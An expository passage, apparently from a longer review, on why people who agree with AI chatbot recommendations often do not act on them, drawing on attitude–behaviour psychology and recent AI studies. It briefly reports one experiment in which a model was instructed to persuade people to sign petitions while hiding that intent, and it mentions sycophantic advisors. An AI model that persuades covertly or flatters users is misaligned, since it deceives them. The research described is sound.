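# Why people who agree with an AI's recommendation often do not act on it

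## Agreeing, enjoying, intending and acting

A person can accept an AI system's advice and then do something else. This mismatch is much older than chatbots, and Tormala and Rucker (2025) note in *Attitudes* that researchers have for more than a century studied how people's opinions relate to their conduct. Much of that research depends on distinctions that people blur in ordinary speech, such as those between thinking a suggestion is right, liking it, planning to follow it and following it.

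An invented case shows how agreeing, enjoying, intending and acting differ. Tom, whose doctor has warned him about his cholesterol, asks a chatbot what he should change about his diet. It asks what he usually eats, then recommends replacing red meat with lentils or beans at three dinners a week because they have less saturated fat, have more fibre and cost less. Tom thinks the reasons are sound. He also enjoys the chat, which is quick and free of scolding. He types "I might try it", then cooks sausages, as he does most Tuesdays.

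### What Tom thought, planned and did

Tom's favourable view of the recommendation is an attitude, which Tormala and Rucker define as someone's general evaluation of a person, object or idea. Attitudes can rest mainly on thoughts or mainly on feelings. Agreement is the thinking part, Tom's judgment that the recommendation, or the reasoning for it, is right. Enjoyment is the feeling part, his liking for the recommendation or the conversation in which it came. Tom could have agreed with the chatbot's advice about fibre without enjoying the conversation, or enjoyed the conversation and thought the advice was wrong.

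Tom enjoyed the chat, but acting on it would mean eating lentils, which he may not enjoy. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour treats intention as the immediate precursor of action. His guide to measuring these things, *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, has people rate a precisely described act on one scale from bad to good and on another from pleasant to unpleasant. For Tom, the act would be "my eating lentils or beans instead of red meat at three dinners a week for the next three months". He might well rate it as good but unpleasant, and neither rating would reflect how much he enjoyed the conversation.

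An intention is what a person says they plan to do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes intentions as instructions that people give themselves. It separates goal intentions, which specify an outcome ("I intend to bring my cholesterol down"), from behavioural intentions, which specify an act ("I intend to cook lentils on Monday"). An intention also has a level, here the number of dinners, and a degree of commitment. "I might try it" specifies no day or number and leaves the commitment open. If a researcher asked Tom how likely he was to make the change, on a scale from 1 to 7, he might circle 4 or 5. The researcher would then have to decide whether a 5 counts as an intention.

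Behaviour is what researchers observe a person doing, such as choosing, paying, signing or turning up. Suppose the chat had ended with a button that added a bag of lentils to Tom's grocery order, and he had clicked it. That would be behaviour, but he would have made the choice on the spot, with one click and the reasons still on the screen. Cooking the lentils is an action he has to carry out later, perhaps on a wet Thursday when he is hungry and has sausages in the fridge, and he might leave the bag in the cupboard for a year.

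Some researchers use an incentivised decision, in which the choice participants make on the spot has real consequences, usually in money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the split for anyone who won. Such a decision is stronger evidence than a rating, though it still takes only a moment. Later action is harder to observe, so researchers often ask people about it instead. Ajzen suggests contacting participants again after three months to ask whether they did what was being studied. Bad memory and vanity can distort their answers, and *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026), on smartphone use, objects to self-reports because of such inaccuracy.

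### Two gaps, and the reverse case

In the example above, Tom judged the recommendation favourably but formed no plan to follow it, which is an attitude–intention gap. If he had written "lentils" on the kitchen calendar for Tuesday and cooked sausages that day anyway, he would have had a plan and failed to carry it out, which is an intention–behaviour gap. Both cases end in the same dinner, but they probably call for different remedies. A reminder at six o'clock might help Tom if he had planned to cook lentils, but would only confuse him if he hadn't.

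Sheeran and Webb break down the second gap with a grid that crosses intending with acting. They call the people who intend to act and then do not "inclined abstainers". Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, a review of how health psychologists study the gap, set out a version of the grid with a name for every cell:

| | Acts | Does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends to act** | Successful intender | Unsuccessful intender |
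| **Does not intend to act** | Disinclined actor | Abstainer |

The size of the gap is then a simple fraction:

intention–behaviour gap = unsuccessful intenders ÷ (successful intenders + unsuccessful intenders)

The intention–behaviour gap can be small even when few people follow a recommendation. Suppose 100 people have Tom's conversation. Eighty agree with the recommendation, 20 of those 80 plan to follow it, and 15 of the 20 do so. The gap is 5 in 20, or 25%, but only 15 of the 100 people have changed their dinners. The formula leaves out the 60 people who agreed but never planned to act.

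The grid can also classify single occasions rather than whole people. *To Stop or Not to Stop* applies it to individual sessions of phone use. One could do the same with dinners, and Tom could then count as succeeding on Monday and failing on Friday.

Some apparent gaps come from careless measurement. Jekauc and colleagues repeat an old rule that measures of intention and behaviour must match in target, action, context and time. If Tom says he intends to eat better this year and a researcher counts his lentil dinners next week, a count of zero proves very little, because he may have given up butter instead or may plan to start in March.

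People can also act without changing their minds. Suppose Tom had believed for years that he ate too much red meat. The chatbot would not need to convince him, but it could ask which evening he will start and what is in the cupboard. If he then cooks the lentils, the conversation has changed what he eats but not what he thinks. In politics, getting people who already agree to act is called mobilisation, as distinct from changing minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to conversations in which an AI system asks people to sign petitions. A person might also act without agreeing at all, out of politeness or to end the conversation. Researchers who recorded only opinions would miss both groups.

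The reverse case includes more than the grid's "disinclined actor". A disinclined actor does something without having planned it, as Tom would if his wife cooked the lentils and he ate them. The mobilised Tom has a plan by the time he acts, but his attitude has not changed.

### The advisor, the argument and the act

The question "Was it convincing?" is ambiguous. Tom may think well of the chatbot, of its case for lentils, or of eating lentils, and a questionnaire can contain items about any of these. Maier and colleagues had participants rate their advisor's honesty and competence and, in separate items, how convincing and how good the advice was. None of these ratings is a judgement of the act in question, giving money to charity.

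*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025), a study of AI-written reasons for watching a film, shows how similar the wording of such items can be. Participants rated whether the text helped them to trust the recommendation and whether it helped them to tell how much they would like the film, both of which concern the explanation. They also answered "How willing are you to watch this recommended movie?", which concerns the act. Feng and colleagues list this last item as a behaviour outcome, although it is a scale rating of intention. Such labels are common enough that it is worth checking the question participants answered before relying on the variable's name.

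Liking a thing also differs from liking to do something about it. In Tormala and Rucker's example, someone may be very fond of Yosemite National Park and still dislike the idea of visiting it because of the drive, the crowds and the cost. Tom can likewise approve of lentils and dread his children's reaction to them. The most useful question for predicting what he will cook is how he feels about cooking lentils on weekday evenings. Asking what he thinks of lentils is less useful, and asking what he thinks of the chatbot's competence is less useful still.

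### Asking for advice and meeting persuasion

The chatbot in Tom's kitchen is acting as a conversational recommender, a system that suggests options or actions through dialogue. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2020) describes older recommender systems as mostly one-shot, meaning that the software estimates a user's preferences from past behaviour and displays a ranked list. In a conversational system, the user can state preferences, ask about a suggestion and reject it with a reason. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) adds that the dialogue should run over several turns, not just one question and answer. A general-purpose chatbot may not have been built as a recommender, but it acts as one whenever someone asks it what to watch, buy or eat.

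Tom asked for his advice, but people do not always ask. *Advise with Permission?*, on advice between humans, distinguishes advice that the recipient has permitted, advice that someone volunteers, and advice that someone imposes after the recipient has declined it. With AI systems, it matters at least as much whether someone has decided in advance what the user should do. Before the user types anything, developers and researchers can give a language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, a set of standing instructions called the system prompt. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the system prompt explained that a user would ask for advice about a donation, described the lottery and asked the model to keep to the subject. It named no amount for the model to aim for. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the system prompt told the model to persuade the participant to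 sign a particular petition without revealing that intent.

The two kinds of conversation may look much the same on the screen. Tom might have read the same sentences about fibre if a lentil importer had written the system prompt. But researchers need to interpret the evidence from them differently. An AI instructed to persuade pushes everyone the same way, so researchers can count how many people went that way. An AI that advises may tell one person to give more and another to give less, and the two changes can cancel in the average. It may also endorse what the person was going to do anyway. Someone who faithfully follows a sycophantic advisor, human or AI, will not visibly change course, because such an advisor tends to affirm what the user already thinks or wants.

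### Terms for reading the experiments

Comparing people who chose to talk to a chatbot about food with people who didn't can't show whether the conversation changed what they ate, since the first group was probably thinking about its diet already. Researchers instead use random assignment, which leaves to chance which version of the experiment, or condition, each participant gets. Maier and colleagues had three conditions, in which participants discussed their decision with an AI, discussed it with another person, or received no advice. The control is the condition used as a baseline, such as receiving no advice. It can also be a conversation about something irrelevant, such as recycling, which is one of the topics Hackenburg and colleagues used, so that both groups chat with an AI and only the subject differs.

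A treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome that the random assignment produces. Suppose 20% of people in a diet condition cook lentils in the following week, against 12% in the control. The effect is 8 percentage points. The same result is also a rise of two-thirds, which sounds larger, so it matters whether a figure is in percentage points or in per cent. The 12% represents people who would have cooked lentils without any help, and without a control group they would have been counted as part of the chatbot's effect. Because the effect is an average, it also hides differences between individuals. Eight points could mean that 8 people in 100 took up lentils, or that 14 took them up and 6 who had been going to cook them were put off.

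Ratings have no natural unit, so researchers often convert them into a standardised difference, commonly written *d*. They divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If intention averages 4.6 on a seven-point scale in the diet condition and 4.0 in the control, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.6 ÷ 1.5, or 0.4. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, follows the convention that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Hackenburg and colleagues standardise slightly differently, dividing each person's change in attitude by the spread of ratings before the conversation. Neither number converts directly into a percentage-point change in how many people act, so one cannot say whether an effect of 0.4 on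 attitudes is larger than an effect of 8 points on behaviour.

A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, from 1 (in perfect step) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to −1 (in perfect opposition). If intention ratings and lentil dinners correlate at 0.5, intention accounts for 0.5 squared, or 25%, of the variation in dinners. Some researchers call the remaining 75% the intention–behaviour gap. Jekauc and colleagues discuss this as an alternative to counting the people who intended to act but did not. The two methods measure different things, so a gap "of 75%" is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it. A correlation also does not show what would happen if someone changed people's intentions. Sheeran and Webb stress that changing a good predictor of behaviour may have little effect on the behaviour itself.

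The result can also depend on whether researchers correlate agreement with action across people or across conditions. The first comparison tests whether people who agreed more also cooked more. The second tests whether the versions of a conversation that increased agreement the most also increased cooking the most. Hackenburg and colleagues make the second comparison, with petitions instead of cooking. For example, the people who agree most may be the most likely to cook in every version, even if the version that produces the most agreement leads no more people to cook than the others do.

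## Psychological theories of why the links break

In the late 1960s many social psychologists were ready to abandon the concept of attitudes, because what people told researchers so often didn't match what they did. The theories developed in response give different reasons why Tom can approve of lentils and still cook sausages, and they lead to different predictions about what a more convincing chatbot would achieve.

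### Attitudes that predict almost nothing

The sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and noted whether restaurants and hotels served them. Nearly all did, and courteously. He then wrote to ask each establishment whether it would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests", and almost every reply was no. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, treat his 1934 report of the trip as the first systematic study of whether attitudes match behaviour. They also repeat a serious objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple.

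Later researchers compared what the same people said and did. In the 1950s, Dean asked factory workers about labour unions and recorded who came to union meetings. According to the psychologist Kruglanski, roughly 80% of the workers attended no meetings, and 91% of those absentees had favourable attitudes. These workers resemble Tom much more than LaPiere's hoteliers do, because they approved of unions but did not go to the meetings.

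In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that correlations between attitudes and actions were "rarely above .30" and often near zero. At a correlation of .30, attitudes account for 9% of the variation in behaviour. Wicker doubted that people had stable attitudes that guided their actions, and his review persuaded many psychologists that their field had a problem. Not everyone accepted the evidence as representative. Herbert Kelman complained that Wicker had relied on experiments and neglected surveys, in which attitudes and behaviour matched more closely.

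The reply that lasted came from Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who attributed the weak link between attitudes and behaviour to the questions researchers asked. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), they reviewed the published studies and found strong relations only where the attitude and the behaviour matched in at least target and action. Psychologists now call this matching rule the principle of compatibility. The factory study measured attitudes towards the union, without specifying an action, but the behaviour it measured was going to a meeting. A worker could think highly of the union but dislike its meetings.

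Under this principle, general attitudes still predict general patterns of behavior. A worker who likes the union will probably do more of the things that members can do, such as paying dues, voting for a strike or signing a petition, even if nobody can say which. Ajzen and colleagues report that attitudes to institutions, policies and groups correlate well with such collections of acts and poorly with any single one.

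The principle also explains away some apparent gaps between agreeing with an AI and following its advice. Ajzen and Fishbein would expect only a weak correlation between how convincing Tom finds the chatbot's answer and what he cooks, even without any weakness of will.

Asking about the specific act narrows the gap between attitudes and behaviour but does not close it. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) in which researchers had mostly asked about the act itself, for example whether "my engaging in regular physical activity" would be good or bad. Across 426 studies, those attitudes correlated with later behaviour at .30 on average. Wicker had described roughly that figure as the ceiling, so this is real progress, but attitudes still leave 91% of the variation in behaviour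 unexplained. Most of this evidence concerns health, where habits are strong and the right act is often tiresome, so the average may well differ for signing a petition or choosing a film.

### The theory of planned behaviour

A person can approve of an act, even when asked about exactly that act, and have no plan to do it. In *The Theory of Planned Behaviour*, Ajzen (1991) explains this by treating approval as one of three influences on intention. Approval, which the theory calls attitude towards the behaviour, comes from beliefs about the behaviour's consequences. The subjective norm is the pressure a person feels from what others expect. Perceived behavioural control is how far the person thinks they can do it, given what is likely to help or get in the way. Ajzen added control to an older theory, developed with Fishbein, that had only attitude and norm. As Newcastle University's *Theory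 of planned behaviour* explains, people may lack the resources, opportunities or abilities to do something that they and their friends favour.

In its simplest form the theory is a weighted sum:

intention = (*w*₁ × attitude) + (*w*₂ × social norm) + (*w*₃ × perceived control)

Researchers estimate the weights from data, and the weights vary by behaviour. Suppose the weights for cooking lentils are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and Tom rates everything from −3 to +3. After the chat, he is strongly in favour of cooking them. But he suspects his family would rather he didn't, he gets home late, and he has never cooked lentils before.

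| | Tom's rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +2.5 | 0.3 | +0.75 |
| Social norm | −1 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| Perceived control | −1 | 0.4 | −0.40 |
| **Intention** | | | **+0.05** |

Tom's intention is close to zero, although he strongly approves. Further argument about fibre would hardly help, because even if the chatbot raised his attitude to the maximum of +3, his intention would rise by only 0.15, to 0.20. If it instead walked him through a twenty-minute recipe with tinned lentils, and his sense of control rose from −1 to +1 while his opinion of lentils stayed the same, his intention would rise by 0.8, to 0.85.

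Treating intention as a simple sum of attitude, social norms and perceived control may overstate the power of argument. Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt (2020), in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, describe perceived control as changing how much the other two influences count. They cite three studies, on voting, household waste and energy use, in which attitude had more effect on intentions, and social norms had less, among people who felt in control. It is less clear whether the same holds for diet. If it does, an argument for eating lentils would have the least effect on the intentions of people who feel least able to cook them.

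Ajzen defines intention as how hard people are willing to try and how much effort they plan to make, so Tom's "I might try it" would count as a weak intention. In the theory, a strong intention leads to action only when the person both has control over the action and feels that they do. Even if Tom is determined to cook lentils, he can't if the shop has none.

Bosnjak and colleagues counted more than 4,200 papers on the theory by April 2020, and the average correlations fit it reasonably well. Conner and Norman report a correlation of .51 between attitude and intention, and .42 between intention and behaviour. If attitude affected behaviour only through intention, attitude and behaviour should correlate at .51 × .42, or about .21. The observed figure is .30, so some of the connection does not pass through intention. But when Conner and Norman also controlled for past behaviour, which isolates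 changes in behaviour, that part of the connection shrank to .04, too small to distinguish from zero. For someone like Tom, who would be starting something new, approval seems to matter mainly if it leads to an intention to act.

Whether attitudes affect behaviour only through intentions may depend on how much effort the behaviour takes. Bagozzi, Yi and Baumgartner (1990), in *The level of effort required for behaviour as a moderator*, ran a field experiment that varied how hard it was for people to get at the thing they had an attitude towards. When the act took substantial effort, attitudes affected it only through intentions. An act that takes one click, such as adding lentils to a grocery order, might need very little intention, so a study of clicks could show that agreement and action are correlated when a study of what people eat for dinner would not.

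### Thinking it good and wanting to do it

How pleasant people find an act predicts their behaviour better than how sensible they find it. Psychologists call the first judgement an experiential attitude and the second an instrumental attitude. In the research that Conner and Norman review, experiential attitudes correlate with behaviour at .30 and instrumental attitudes at .19. When researchers enter both into the same analysis, the difference widens, to .28 against .10. A chatbot that lists the benefits of fibre is trying to change instrumental attitudes, the weaker predictor.

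Some experiments support this. Carfora and colleagues sent people messages about either how eating fruit and vegetables feels or what it does for health, and compared both with no message. The messages about feelings changed people's experiential attitudes, which changed their intentions and then what they ate. Rhodes and colleagues pooled 32 studies of attempts to change how people felt about physical activity. Feelings shifted by 0.43 standard deviations. In the 14 studies that also tracked exercise, exercise rose by 0.38 standard deviations, and larger shifts in feelings were associated with larger shifts in exercise.

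A chatbot that people enjoy talking to won't necessarily get them to eat lentils. By the principle of compatibility, Tom's enjoyment of the conversation should instead predict things such as whether he opens the chatbot again.

Richard Bagozzi, a marketing scholar and psychologist, argued in 1992 that even people who judge an act favourably in every respect must also desire to do it before they form an intention. The theory of planned behaviour does not include this desire. For example, many people have never visited a museum across town that they believe to be excellent, expect to enjoy and could easily reach. Their attitude, social norm and control are all positive, but they never feel like going. On Bagozzi's account, that is enough to explain why they never plan to go.

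Bagozzi and Kimmel measured desires alongside the usual variables and found that desires had strong direct effects on intentions, and that attitudes influenced intentions mostly through desires. Perugini and Bagozzi (2001), in *The role of desires and anticipated emotions*, found that attitudes, norms and perceived control influenced intentions only through desires. Knowing how much people approved of an action did not improve predictions of their intentions once the researchers knew how much people wanted to do it.

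The result is suggestive, but "I want to do this" and "I plan to do this" are so similar that people who agree with one will tend to agree with the other on the same questionnaire, whatever they actually want or plan. Bagozzi's argument still gives researchers a reason to ask about wanting separately. If they record only "the advice is right" and "I will follow it", they cannot tell whether a person who accepts the first but not the second lacks the means, the support of other people or the desire to act.

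### From the plan to the act

Suppose the chatbot succeeds and Tom plans to cook lentils. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, examined how much such a change in intention changes behaviour. Earlier research had mostly correlated people's existing intentions with what they later did. Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experimental tests in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions and researchers had then measured their behaviour. On average, the treatments produced a medium-to-large change in intentions (*d* = 0.66) and a small-to-medium change in behaviour (*d* = 0.36).

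Other reviewers have found the same drop, in varying sizes:

| Review | Experiments | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006 | 47, various behaviours | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012 | 11, physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, 2016 | 25, physical activity or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, takes Webb and Sheeran's 2006 result as a sign that people's intentions control their behaviour less than correlational studies had suggested. That may be too pessimistic. If intention and behaviour correlate at .42, and the link is entirely causal, then raising intention by 0.66 standard deviations should raise behaviour by 0.66 × .42, or 0.28. Webb and Sheeran observed slightly more, 0.36. The drop from 0.66 to 0.36 is therefore about what one would expect from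 the imperfect correlation between intention and behaviour, without any further failure.

A better reason for caution comes from 15 other studies that Webb and Sheeran examined, in which the treatment barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. Part of the 0.36 change in behaviour therefore probably came from something other than stronger intentions, such as greater confidence. Subtracting 0.20 from 0.36 would not isolate the effect of intentions, because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

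Changed intentions had more effect on behaviour when people had more control over the act. They had less effect when people did the act often and in the same surroundings, where habit tends to take over, and when researchers followed people for longer than eleven and a half weeks. Most of these conditions work against Tom, who cooks dinner several times a week in the same kitchen and whose doctor wants the change to last.

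Intentions also weaken over time. Conner and Godin compared people whose intentions stayed stable between two measurements with people whose intentions changed. Intention correlated with behaviour at .60 in the stable group and .27 in the unstable group. A study that asks about plans right after a chat with an AI measures an intention that is only a few minutes old, and the answer doesn't show whether that intention will last.

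The best-known remedy is the implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, then I will do Y". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed the idea. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the if-part specifies when and where to act, which a goal intention leaves open, and the then-part specifies what to do. The person mentally ties the cue to the response, so meeting the cue starts the action and leaves less to remember or decide at the time. Tom's plan might be "If I come through the door on Monday evening, then I will put the lentils on before I sit down". He makes the decision on Sunday, when he is not yet hungry.

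An early meta-analysis of 94 studies, with over 8,000 participants, found that such plans had an effect of *d* = 0.65 on reaching goals. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. The plans worked better when people put them in if–then form, rehearsed them, and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

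That dependence on motivation limits who can benefit. In the first section's group of 100 people, 20 planned to follow the advice and 5 of those failed to. An if–then plan is meant to help those 5. It is much less useful to the 60 who agreed with the advice but never meant to follow it, and a chatbot that asks everyone "Which evening will you start?" may annoy most of them.

### The Campbell paradigm

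All these theories treat agreeing, intending and acting as separate links in a chain, and explain inaction as a break in it. A rival school rejects the idea of a chain. In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell suggested that stating an opinion and acting on it express the same attitude but differ in difficulty. Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig turned this suggestion into a mathematical model in 2010, called the Campbell paradigm, which researchers have applied mostly to environmental behaviour.

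Campbell's idea gives a different reading of LaPiere's trip. Refusing a Chinese couple by letter is easier than refusing them in person, when they are standing at the desk, well dressed and polite. A moderately prejudiced hotelier would therefore refuse them by letter but accept them at the desk, which is no more inconsistent than a moderate jumper clearing a low bar and knocking down a high one. A hotelier would be inconsistent if they turned the couple away at the desk and then wrote back that Chinese guests were welcome.

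In the model, each person has a single level of attitude and each act has a difficulty, which covers effort, time, money, awkwardness and going against custom. The log-odds of an act are the natural logarithm of the probability that the person does it divided by the probability that they don't. The model sets them equal to attitude minus difficulty:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = attitude − difficulty

When attitude and difficulty are equal, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. Suppose Tom's attitude to looking after his heart is 1. Agreeing with the chatbot is easy, with a difficulty of −1. Saying he intends to cook lentils is harder, at 0.5, and cooking them is harder still, at 2.

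| | Difficulty | Attitude − difficulty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | −1 | 2 | 88% |
| Intending | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Acting | 2 | −1 | 27% |

Out of 100 people like Tom, 88 would agree with the recommendation and 27 would act on it, even though nothing has gone wrong in any of them. The size of the gap between agreeing and acting depends on how much harder it is to cook than to agree.

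Critics, who at one point included Campbell himself, have called this kind of explanation circular. If a researcher infers Tom's attitude from the fact that he cooks lentils, using that attitude to explain why he cooks them adds little. Kaiser and colleagues answer that researchers can separate the evidence for the attitude from the act they want to explain. A researcher can estimate the attitude from a questionnaire about a range of opinions and habits, then test whether it predicts something not on the questionnaire, such as whether the person picks the vegetarian lunch in a canteen.

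A more telling disagreement with Ajzen is about what an intention does. In the theory of planned behaviour, forming an intention helps cause the act. In the Campbell model, saying "I intend to" is just another behaviour that people with a favourable attitude find fairly easy. So among people with the same attitude, those who said they intended to cook should be no more likely to cook than those who didn't. With the numbers above, about 45 people in 100 would state an intention and not act, and about 10 would act without stating one.

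At first sight, the correlations favour Ajzen. Intention predicts behaviour better than attitude does (.42 against .30), and attitude adds little to the prediction once researchers know the intention. A defender of the Campbell model could answer that both ratings imperfectly measure one underlying attitude, and that the intention question measures it better because its wording is closer to the act. It is harder to tell which theory the success of if–then plans supports. Gollwitzer would say that a plan helps people carry out their intention. Kaiser could say that the plan lowers the difficulty of cooking by removing the need to remember and decide, while the attitude stays the same.

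### When an AI raises agreement

The most useful disagreement between the theories is about a simple experiment. One group talks to an AI that makes a strong case for an act, another group talks to it about something else, and the first group ends up agreeing more with the case for the act.

| Theory | Expected result if only agreement rises | What could change action without more agreement |
|---|---|---|
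| Theory of planned behaviour | Intention rises by the increase in attitude times its weight; action follows if people have the means | More social support, or more control |
| Bagozzi's account | Intention stays flat unless people also come to want the act | A stronger desire to act |
| Implementation intentions | Little change in action unless people also decide when and how | An if–then plan, for people who already intend to act |
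| Campbell paradigm | Agreement, intention and action all rise, by the same amount in log-odds | Making the act easier |

Equal steps in log-odds can produce different changes in percentage points. If the AI raised the attitude in the last example from 1 to 1.5, agreement would rise from 88% to 92%, intention from 62% to 73% and action from 27% to 38%. Action would gain 11 points and agreement only 4, because nearly everyone already agreed. On this model, a small rise in agreement could accompany a larger rise in behaviour.

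The Campbell model also allows agreement to rise without any change in attitude. An AI might be so agreeable that saying yes to it takes no effort, which would lower the difficulty of agreeing. If that difficulty fell from −1 to −2, agreement would rise from 88% to 95% and action would stay at 27%. This makes the model harder to refute than it looks, because if agreement rises and action does not, its defenders can say afterwards that only the difficulty of agreeing changed. To test it fairly, researchers would have to estimate the difficulties in advance.

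Existing experiments, nearly all without AI, support the Campbell paradigm more than one might expect. Conner and Norman describe a 2016 meta-analysis, led by Paschal Sheeran, of 87 interventions that had succeeded in changing attitudes. Attitudes improved by *d* = 0.47, intentions by 0.48 and behaviour by 0.38. They also cite Daniel O'Keefe, who found across 317 studies that persuasive messages had effects of similar size on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Ajzen holds that approval is only one of three influences on intention, so one might expect the effect to shrink from attitudes to intentions, but on average it did not.

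This also has ordinary explanations. A programme that persuades people to exercise often shows them how and introduces them to others who do it, so it may raise their sense of control and strengthen social norms as well as change attitudes, which a chatbot that only argues might not do. The 2016 analysis also excluded every intervention that had failed to change attitudes, just as Webb and Sheeran's excluded those that had failed to change intentions. Choosing studies for their success on one measure tends to exaggerate the effect on that measure. When Steinmetz and colleagues analysed 70 interventions that set out to change attitudes or intentions, whether or not they succeeded, the effect was only 0.24 on attitudes and 0.34 on intentions.

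Averages like these show that persuasion can change behaviour, but not that the most persuasive version of a message changes it most. Webb and Sheeran's studies offer some evidence that larger changes in intention go with larger changes in behaviour (the two correlated at .57), but the studies also differed in their topics, participants and methods. A cleaner test keeps the request the same and varies only how the AI argues for it. Hackenburg and colleagues did this by giving an AI persuasion strategies built on theories like these.

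## Rating-scale studies of AI recommendations

The easiest way to find out whether people will follow an AI's recommendation is to ask them as soon as they have read it. Researchers show participants a recommendation, or let them chat with a system, then ask them to rate statements, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 or 7 (strongly agree). Because the study takes one sitting and participants don't have to do anything afterwards, it can reveal an attitude–intention gap but not an intention–behaviour gap.

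### What the questionnaires ask

Four recent studies show the range of questions researchers have asked. Feng and colleagues tested AI-written reasons for watching a film. *Opening the black box* (Ebrahimi, Hoffmann and Schneider, 2026) compared two chatbots that answer questions about sustainable consumption. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same case for recycling or public transport as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) used a chatbot that objected to what participants said they were about to do.

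| | Agreement | Enjoyment or other feeling | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | "The text helps me to trust the recommendation" | "The text makes me want to watch this movie" | "How willing are you to watch this recommended movie?" |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | "I have trust in the chatbot's responses" | None | "I intend to make sustainable consumption decisions" |
| Alavi and colleagues | "How convincing did you find the arguments about recycling?" | "I enjoyed the way this experience delivered the information" | "how has your intention to recycle whenever possible changed?" |
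| Cox and colleagues | "The message was convincing" | "The message made me feel annoyed" | An open question, which people answered in their own words |

The agreement items range from ratings of a chatbot's responses in general to ratings of one set of arguments, and the items about feelings vary even more. Feng and colleagues average "The text makes me want to watch this movie" with an item on how much easier the text would make it to pick a recommendation, and call the result an affective score. The first item measures desire, in Bagozzi's sense, and nearly duplicates the intention question. The second measures convenience, and neither measures whether people enjoyed reading the text.

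### Explaining a film recommendation

Feng and colleagues showed 759 Americans a list of ten popular films and asked which ones they had seen. For each film that a participant ticked, they displayed a recommendation that the language model GPT-4 Turbo had written in advance, and moved on to another if the participant had already seen that one too. Chance decided which of three versions people got. Some got the recommendation with no explanation. Others got a generic explanation, which discussed only the recommended film, or a contextualised one, which tied it to films the participant had seen. Participants gave 2,716 sets of ratings on seven-point scales, with these averages:

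| | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (trust, understanding, chance to give feedback) | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Affective | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Usefulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Intention to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Contextualised explanations raised the cognitive score by 0.44 points and the intention score by 0.24 compared with no explanation. Both gains held in a stricter analysis that accounted for each person rating several films, but the smaller gains in the affective and usefulness scores did not. Participants therefore seem to have understood and trusted these recommendations more and been slightly more willing to watch the films, but there is no solid evidence that they liked the texts more.

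The generic explanations did about as well as no explanation on the first three scores, but people who read them were less willing to watch the films (4.36 against 4.61). This difference could easily be chance, since the stricter analysis estimates the drop at 0.23 points with a standard error of 0.13. If the drop is real, it may be because a paragraph about plot and characters gives readers more chances to spot something they dislike.

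Intention has the lowest score in every column of the table, but the difference between 5.4 for agreement and 4.9 for intention does not by itself show an attitude–intention gap. The items measure different things, so a 5 for "helps me to trust" is not equivalent to a 5 for "willing to watch". If Feng and colleagues had asked whether people were willing to watch the film some day, intention might have scored highest. The meaningful comparisons are between versions on the same item.

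The researchers also interviewed 30 participants, many of whom said they would not watch a film that wasn't their type, however good the explanation. One man said the recommended films did not interest him, but he felt he understood they "weren't for me". The explanation had succeeded, but a researcher who looked only at intention to watch would count it as a failure. The type of film mattered in the ratings too. People were 0.42 points less willing to watch comedies than adventure films, a bigger difference than the one between a contextualised explanation and none.

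Feng and colleagues asked participants to rate the explanation and ignore the film, but the interviews suggested that many rated the two together. A low score for persuasiveness could mean that the text was poor or that the reader dislikes musicals. The researchers did not record whether participants watched any of the films.

### How structural equation models link the ratings

Feng and colleagues compared each rating across versions separately. Ebrahimi and colleagues went further and tried to trace how a chatbot's design changes people's intentions through trust and other impressions. They recruited 417 people from a community of IT specialists and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that displayed its reasoning step by step before answering or one that gave only the answer. Participants asked at least three questions about sustainable consumption, chatted for at least three minutes and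 then filled in the questionnaire.

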